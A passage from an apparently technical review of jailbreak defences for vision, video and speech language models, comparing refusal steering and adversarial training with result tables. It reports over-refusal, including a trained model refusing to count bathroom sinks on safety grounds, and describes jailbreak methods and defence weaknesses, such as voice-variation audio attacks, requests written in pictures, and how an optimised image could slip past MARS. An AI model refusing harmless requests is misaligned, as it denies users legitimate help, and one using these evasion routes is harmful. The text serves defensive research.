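The reason was another form of the shift, in which pictures had a large component along the refusal direction whatever they showed. Suppose the second coordinate measures refusal, the model refuses at 2.5 or above, a harmless picture scores 1.8 and a harmful one scores 2.2. With α = 0.5, the scores become 2.7 and 3.3, and the model refuses both. Only an α between about 0.14 and 0.39 would separate these two pictures, and with thousands of different pictures there may be no value that separates all the harmful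 ones from the harmless ones.

D'Incà and colleagues estimate the common component with pictures of plain random colours, which contain no harmful or harmless subject matter. If these average 2.0 in the example, subtracting that average leaves −0.2 for the harmless picture and +0.2 for the harmful one. Their full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering or MARS, has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation μ of the coloured pictures from the input's activation.
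2. Measure what remains along the text refusal direction. If the result is zero or negative, leave the activation alone.
3. Otherwise, push the activation towards refusal by its distance to the nearer of two points, the average refused text prompt and the average accepted one.

The method chooses one layer to steer, using text examples and the coloured pictures. It acts only when the model produces its first token.

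The steering strength in MARS, which D'Incà and colleagues call adaptive, doesn't depend on how harmful the input looks. The formula divides by the size of the component along d, so an input whose component is barely above zero gets as large a push as one whose component is far above zero, if both are the same distance from the text averages. This makes MARS closer to CAST's conditional steering, which is either on or off. An unusual harmless input that falls just on the wrong side of zero could therefore get a large push.

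The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused. For pictures, the request was to write a caption. Gemma 3 has no video result.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Molmo2 8B | InternVL 3.5 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures, no defence | 18.2 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 22.9 |
| Unsafe pictures, MARS | 43.3 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 78.5 | 51.1 |
| Safe pictures, MARS | 1.3 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
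| Unsafe videos, no defence | – | 28.8 | 4.7 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| Unsafe videos, MARS | – | 69.2 | 11.9 | 88.2 | 78.2 |

The picture results are the best evidence for transfer from text. Although the method used no harmful pictures, it raised refusals of unsafe pictures by at least 25 percentage points on every model, and the models refused safe pictures much less often than unsafe ones. The subtraction kept refusals of safe pictures down. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of them and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%.

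Text-based steering without this correction did much worse. AdaSteer, which sets its strength from two directions learned on text, raised refusals of unsafe pictures by less than five points on every model. SASA, a detector trained on image data, caught 90.0% of unsafe pictures on Gemma 3 but also refused 71.1% of the safe ones, so training on the right type of input doesn't guarantee a better balance between catching unsafe inputs and accepting safe ones.

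Several other results weaken the case for MARS. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on a broad test of questions about images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, even though the model refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures, so the caption test evidently missed most of the damage. D'Incà and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. On a set of picture jailbreaks, InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of requests by this count, but a separate safety classifier rated only 79.8% of its answers safe, so at least 8.5% of the answers contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

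The large gains on Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 show that the text direction can trigger refusal on video, but not that it separates harmful videos from harmless ones. The benchmark paired unsafe videos with innocent-sounding questions, and D'Incà and colleagues report no corresponding refusal rate for safe videos. Pictures needed a correction because they all leaned towards refusal. If videos have a similar bias that the coloured pictures don't fully remove, MARS would also refuse many safe videos.

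Other steering defences for vision-language models need different data. ASTRA, as described by D'Incà and colleagues, takes its steering directions from adversarial images, so a version for speech would need new examples. According to Azov and colleagues, VLM-Guard moves activations away from an estimated unsafe direction at runtime. A method like this could count as transfer only if the direction came from a different type of input from the one being defended.

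### Does any of this transfer to speech?

The most relevant evidence comes from a preliminary experiment for OmniSteer. Before training the small networks, Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni with fixed vectors, including the refusal vector from text alone and the shared direction calculated from all types of input. They tested both on requests split between text and either an image, a recording or a video. The table gives percentages averaged over the three combinations.

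| Strength | Harmful refused, text vector | Harmful refused, shared direction | Benign accepted, text vector | Benign accepted, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 0.02 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 38.8 | 46.2 |

At the lowest strength, the text vector did almost exactly as well as the shared direction, which used every type of input. On requests split between text and speech, the text vector raised refusals from 83.7% to 95.8%, while acceptance of benign requests fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. This is evidence that a text direction can work on speech, from a test that, unlike the MARS video test, included benign requests. The shared direction had an advantage only at strengths that caused substantial over-refusal.

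The speech and text experiments weren't fully independent, however. Wang and colleagues derived the text vector from written versions of the same requests they later tested in split form. They also used a speech synthesiser, so the recordings had clear words and little else. Recordings of people also contain tone, hesitation and background sound, and a listener may need some of these to recognise a threat. A fair test would use new requests, different speakers and harmful meaning that a transcript doesn't capture.

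These steering experiments also did not include an attacker who optimises an image or recording against the defence. Such an attacker could target an obvious weakness in MARS, which leaves an activation unchanged whenever its component along the refusal direction is zero or negative. An optimised image might produce harmful output while keeping that component at or below zero. Zou and colleagues tested optimised images, but on a defence trained with image data. The closest evidence for a defence trained only on text comes from Rando and colleagues, whose circuit breakers gave a fusion model partial protection against optimised images.

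## Adversarial training for models that take images and speech

The steering experiments on pictures and recordings did not test an attacker who optimises the input against the defence. Adversarial training simulates that attacker in its inner step. When a model takes several types of input, the developer has to choose which inputs the inner step can alter and which part of the model to train against those changes. Researchers have trained the image encoder on altered pictures, trained the language model and its connection to the encoder on altered pictures and text together, and trained the language model on text alone in the hope that the protection carries over to other types of input.

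### A separate budget for each type of input

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the limits on an attack as

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for every input type i

where δᵢ is the change to that input and εᵢ its budget. For pictures, the usual measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value:

‖δ‖_∞ = max |δⱼ| ≤ ε

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so researchers usually give ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 32/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to 32 steps, about an eighth of the range. A mid-grey of 128 could become anything from 96 to 160, which many viewers would notice as grain. Changes within a budget of 8/255, about 3% of the range, are much harder to see.

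A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. With a budget of 8/255, each can take up to 17 values, so the number of allowed pictures has more than 400,000 digits. The set of 20-token strings that R2D2 searched is far smaller, but pictures are much easier to search because the algorithm can use gradients and only has to trim any change that exceeds the budget.

However, the perturbation budget excludes some attacks. For example, an image that contains a written harmful request differs too much from an ordinary photograph to fall within a small ε of it.

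This problem is worse for speech. A recording is also a long list of numbers, and limiting how much each can change keeps any added noise quiet. But saying the same sentence in another accent changes almost every number. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models on 100 harmful spoken requests. Plain recordings got a harmful answer 7.1% of the time. When the attacker could try several versions that differed in accent, emotion, speed, language and similar features, at least one worked for 45.8% of requests. This was the most successful attack in the study, and training on quiet noise would not have included such recordings.

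### Making the image encoder robust

Robust CLIP, a method from 2024, fine-tunes CLIP, an image encoder that many vision-language models use, to produce nearly the same vectors for an altered picture as for the original. If it does, the alteration has little effect on the language model, so a developer could replace only the encoder. The adversarial fine-tuning is unsupervised, so it needs pictures but no labels.

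*Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of encoder training to three models. The table gives percentages before and after the training.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Bunny-4B | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, request written in a picture | 36 → 34 | 42 → 38 | 32 → 4 |
| Attack success, picture related to the request | 32 → 25 | 15 → 14 | 31 → 13 |
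| Attack success, average of three text attacks | 53 → 53 | 25 → 27 | 51 → 48 |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures | 54.5 → 50.8 | 55.4 → 50.1 | 65.0 → 58.4 |

Robustness did not extend to text, which is unsurprising because text prompts do not pass through the image encoder. The method also lowered visual accuracy by 3.7 to 6.6 points, and only mPLUG-Owl2 gained much protection.

This is a rather unfair test of Robust CLIP, which trains an encoder to withstand small changes to pixels. Clear writing in an image involves no such change, so a robust encoder should read it as well as before. The results therefore provide little evidence about images with optimised noise. The improvement on mPLUG-Owl2 is harder to explain. That model lost the most accuracy, so part of its apparent safety may come from recognising less of what the images contain.

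Lu and colleagues also trained the projector P, which follows the encoder E. The loss is

‖P(E(x + δ)) − P(E(x))‖²

and the inner step looks for the δ that makes it largest. On LLaVA, attacks with written requests fell from 36% to 4% and those with related pictures from 32% to 16%, while accuracy fell from 55% to 53%. Lu and colleagues conclude that training the projector works better than training the encoder.

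The size of the drop is surprising because this loss has no term for harm or refusal. The projector may have learned to pass on less of the fine detail, including the shapes of letters. Testing how well the model reads harmless writing would help check this.

### Training on pictures and text together

The full method from Lu and colleagues, ProEAT, searches both inputs. It alters pictures within 8/255 and runs 20 rounds of an optimised-string search on the text, then trains the projector and the language model to refuse the result. It also trains on ordinary conversations. Developers normally have to set the balance between these two goals by hand, but ProEAT adjusts it during training:

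w_adv = m_adv / (m_adv + m_normal)

where each m is a moving average of the corresponding loss. If the adversarial loss has recently averaged 3 and the ordinary loss 1, the adversarial part gets a weight of 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on whichever goal is going worse.

The average success rate of five stored attacks, three on text and two on images, fell from 45.2% to 5.4% on LLaVA, from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. Visual accuracy rose by 3.2 points on LLaVA but fell by 0.7 points on Bunny and 3.5 points on mPLUG-Owl2.

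These are large gains, but Lu and colleagues overstate ProEAT's lead over other defences in their abstract. They claim an average margin of 34% over "existing baselines", but 34 points is the average gap between ProEAT and the undefended models. The gap to BlueSuffix, the strongest other defence they tested on all three models, averages about 15 points.

Joint training also seems to have made one attack on LLaVA more successful, even though it trains against more types of input. Requests written in a picture succeeded 4% of the time after projector training and 18% after joint training, while the success rate of attacks with related pictures fell from 16% to zero.

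*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeMLLM, which searches over free vectors instead of pixels or words. It places eight vectors before the harmful request, where the picture would go, and eight after it, where an attacker might add a string. The inner loop adjusts all 16 vectors for 40 steps. The method needs no pixel budget because the vectors stand in for whatever the encoder and projector might produce from a picture.

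The outer step then minimises

−log p(r) − λ log σ(log p(r) − log p(c))

where r is a refusal, c is the opening of a compliant answer, σ squeezes a number to between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1. If r has a probability of 0.1 and c of 0.6, the first term is 2.30 and the second adds 0.19. The second term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and when Yin and colleagues trained with that term alone, the models often wrote strings of meaningless word fragments.

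Yin and colleagues compared SafeMLLM with R2D2 and CAT. They applied R2D2 and CAT only to the language model, using text, and then reconnected it to the image encoder. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

| | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture optimised for compliant openings | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
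| Picture optimised for toxic text | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Optimised string | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Genetic search over text | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Request written in a picture | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Keywords and a related picture | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

The four attacks that optimise their inputs did so against the defended models, so their results are much stronger evidence than replaying stored prompts would give. The attacker could also change the pixels of the optimised pictures without limit.

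These attackers still used standard algorithms and designed nothing specifically for SafeMLLM. The attack that aims for a compliant opening also used the same picture for every request, which Yin and colleagues optimised on 25 requests and tested on 100 others. A separate picture for each request might work better, and so might one optimised for a complete harmful answer, since SafeMLLM trains against the openings of answers.

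Optimising 16 vectors also takes much less computation than optimising a picture, which LLaVA-13B represents with 576 tokens. On that model, one round of training took 39 seconds with SafeMLLM and 264 seconds when the inner step altered pixels. At those speeds, the 250 rounds that Yin and colleagues used take about 3 hours with SafeMLLM and about 18 hours with the pixel version. The two versions were about equally robust to optimised pictures, which never succeeded against either version of LLaVA-13B. On LLaVA-7B, they succeeded 6% of the time against SafeMLLM and 5% against the pixel version.

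The six models' average overall score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 questions about pictures, rose from 28.1 to 29.3, but some models became worse at reading text in pictures. InstructBLIP-7B's reading score fell from 22.6 to 13.5, and MiniGPT-4-13B's from 14.2 to 9.3. A model that reads badly would also resist requests written in pictures, but this can't fully explain the models' resistance, because LLaVA-7B read as well as before and the success rate of those attacks still fell from 40% to zero.

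The effect on over-refusal is less certain. SafeMLLM includes training on 500 ordinary pairs of pictures and questions, and without them the models refused far too often. One model, citing safety, refused to say how many sinks a bathroom had. With the ordinary pairs, answers to 100 everyday questions stayed close to their original quality. However, none of these tests used harmless pictures that look alarming, and text defences made most of their unnecessary refusals on harmless inputs of that kind.

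### Training on text and relying on transfer

The R2D2 and CAT columns show how far adversarial training on text carries over to pictures. CAT cut the average success rate of optimised pictures from 64.0% to 19.8% without using any images, so some robustness transfers. The rate with CAT varied widely between models, at 4% on LLaVA-13B, 24% on InstructBLIP-13B and 50% on MiniGPT-4-13B. On MiniGPT-4-7B, the success rate of requests written in a picture rose from 22% to 28%.

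An ablation of SafeMLLM suggests one reason. When Yin and colleagues removed the vectors in the picture's position and kept those after the request, optimised pictures succeeded 23% of the time on InstructBLIP-13B, almost exactly the rate for CAT, but only 1% of the time on LLaVA-13B. Models evidently differ in how much they need training at the position where the picture enters.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, make the case for using text alone, since every type of input ends up in the language model. Their method is unlearning and has no inner search. It minimises

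½ log p(harmful answer) − log p(refusal) + D

where D measures how far the model's behaviour on ordinary text has moved from the original. The first term keeps falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely, as in CAT. Only adapters in the language model change, so the image encoder stays exactly as vulnerable as it was.

The next table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge.

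| | Attack success, harmful subject in the picture | Attack success, mixed image-text attacks | Visual accuracy | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.7 | 37.5 | 68.2 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 68.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, requests written in pictures | 28.5 | 21.0 | 66.4 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, varied image-text attacks | 7.9 | 6.8 | 68.5 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning protected against both kinds of image attack without reducing visual accuracy, and the same was true for LLaVA-1.6. The training contained no pictures, so the protection transferred from text to images. However, a model trained to predict human preferences scored LLaVA-1.5's answers to ordinary text questions at 0.31, down from 0.49.

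The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that harmful image data adds no benefit, because the text data covered many kinds of harm, while the unlearning data with images came from one small dataset of a single style of attack. With more varied image data, ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well as text unlearning on one test. The variety of the data probably mattered more than the input type, as Chakraborty and colleagues themselves suggest.

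Their image attacks also came from existing collections, so no attacker optimised a picture against the unlearned model. The CAT results partly fill this gap. CAT's training on text carried over to optimised pictures best on LLaVA, which suggests that LLaVA was a fortunate choice for the unlearning tests. A developer using another model shouldn't assume that unlearning would transfer as well.

### How little exists for speech

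Research on attacks has focused on images and video, which feature in 58 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated. Only 9 involve audio. Defences trained on audio are rarer still. Feng and colleagues describe three that change a speech model's weights, and only one of them is adversarial training in the usual sense.

Alexos and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a model that joins a speech encoder to FLAN-T5, an older language model from Google. They used synthetic recordings of harmful requests, with a gradient search as the inner step. Feng and colleagues report that this made the model safer than standard alignment did, but give no figures for the improvement or for any loss in understanding ordinary speech. It is also unclear whether the training protected the model against written jailbreaks. This is too little evidence to support a general claim about adversarial training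 for speech.

Another of the three methods, SEA, creates synthetic embeddings that imitate harmful inputs, so it needs no real audio. Like SafeMLLM, it works on vectors after the encoder, so a developer doesn't have to decide how much noise a waveform may contain. Yin and colleagues haven't tested SafeMLLM on audio or video and warn that it may be ineffective there.

A developer could also adapt MixAT's design by starting from each harmful request in many voices, accents and speeds, then searching for small changes to each recording. This training would cover both quiet noise and the changes of voice that succeeded most often in Feng and colleagues' tests, but synthesising speech for every request would take a lot of computation.

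The defences that Feng and colleagues did test stopped only some attacks and increased refusals of harmless requests. A classifier that screens recordings lowered the average success rate across plain requests and five kinds of attack from 24.5% to 16.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%. A safety instruction in the prompt lowered the success rate to 6.4% but raised these refusals to 46.1%. The classifier hardly affected the attack that varies the voice, which still succeeded 44.1% of the time.

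### Training and runtime defences on the same attacks

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collects 13 attacks and 15 defences for models that take images. Its judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 for both how well it fits the request and how detailed it is. An attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3, so a vague harmful answer doesn't count.

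On LLaVA-1.5, the benchmark compares fine-tuning on VLGuard with one runtime defence, CoCa. CoCa calculates the next token's probabilities with and without a safety instruction and uses the difference to adjust the model's choice. An attack that splits the harmful intent between picture and text succeeded 20.2% of the time without a defence, 1.2% with VLGuard and 0.3% with CoCa. Requests written in pictures succeeded 15.5% of the time without a defence and almost never with either one.

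CoCa therefore did slightly better, but only on one model, and so few attacks still succeeded that the difference hardly matters. The other two attacks were almost useless as tests. One never succeeded against the undefended LLaVA-1.5, and the other, which hides the request in a kind of encoding, succeeded 0.7% of the time. The encoded attack succeeded 56.6% of the time against GPT-4o, a far more capable model. LLaVA-1.5 probably couldn't follow the encoding, so the attack's low success rate isn't evidence about either defence. Jia and colleagues ran their input and output filters on GPT-4o, so those results can't be compared with VLGuard's.

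In tests by Lu and colleagues, training methods protected LLaVA better on average than BlueSuffix, a runtime defence that cleans the picture and text before they reach the model. Attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time with BlueSuffix, compared with 11.2% with VLGuard and 5.4% with ProEAT. ProEAT also did better than BlueSuffix on Bunny (0.2% against 13.2%) and mPLUG-Owl2 (6.8% against 22.6%). BlueSuffix failed mainly on text templates, which still succeeded 65% of the time on LLaVA. It did better than ProEAT on LLaVA when requests were written in pictures, with 6% of attacks succeeding compared with 18%. However, ProEAT is Lu and colleagues' own method, and they ran BlueSuffix with an 8-billion-parameter language model to save computation, which may have weakened it.

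Neither comparison between training and runtime defences included an adaptive attack, and Jia and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained model. Yin and colleagues' results for VLGuard show how misleading it can be to leave out adaptive attacks. On the two LLaVA models, VLGuard let through an average of 1% of requests written in pictures. When the attacker optimised against the defended models, pictures succeeded 62% of the time and strings 52.5%. Researchers would need to test CoCa and BlueSuffix against the same kind of attack to learn whether a runtime defence for images resists such attacks better than training does.
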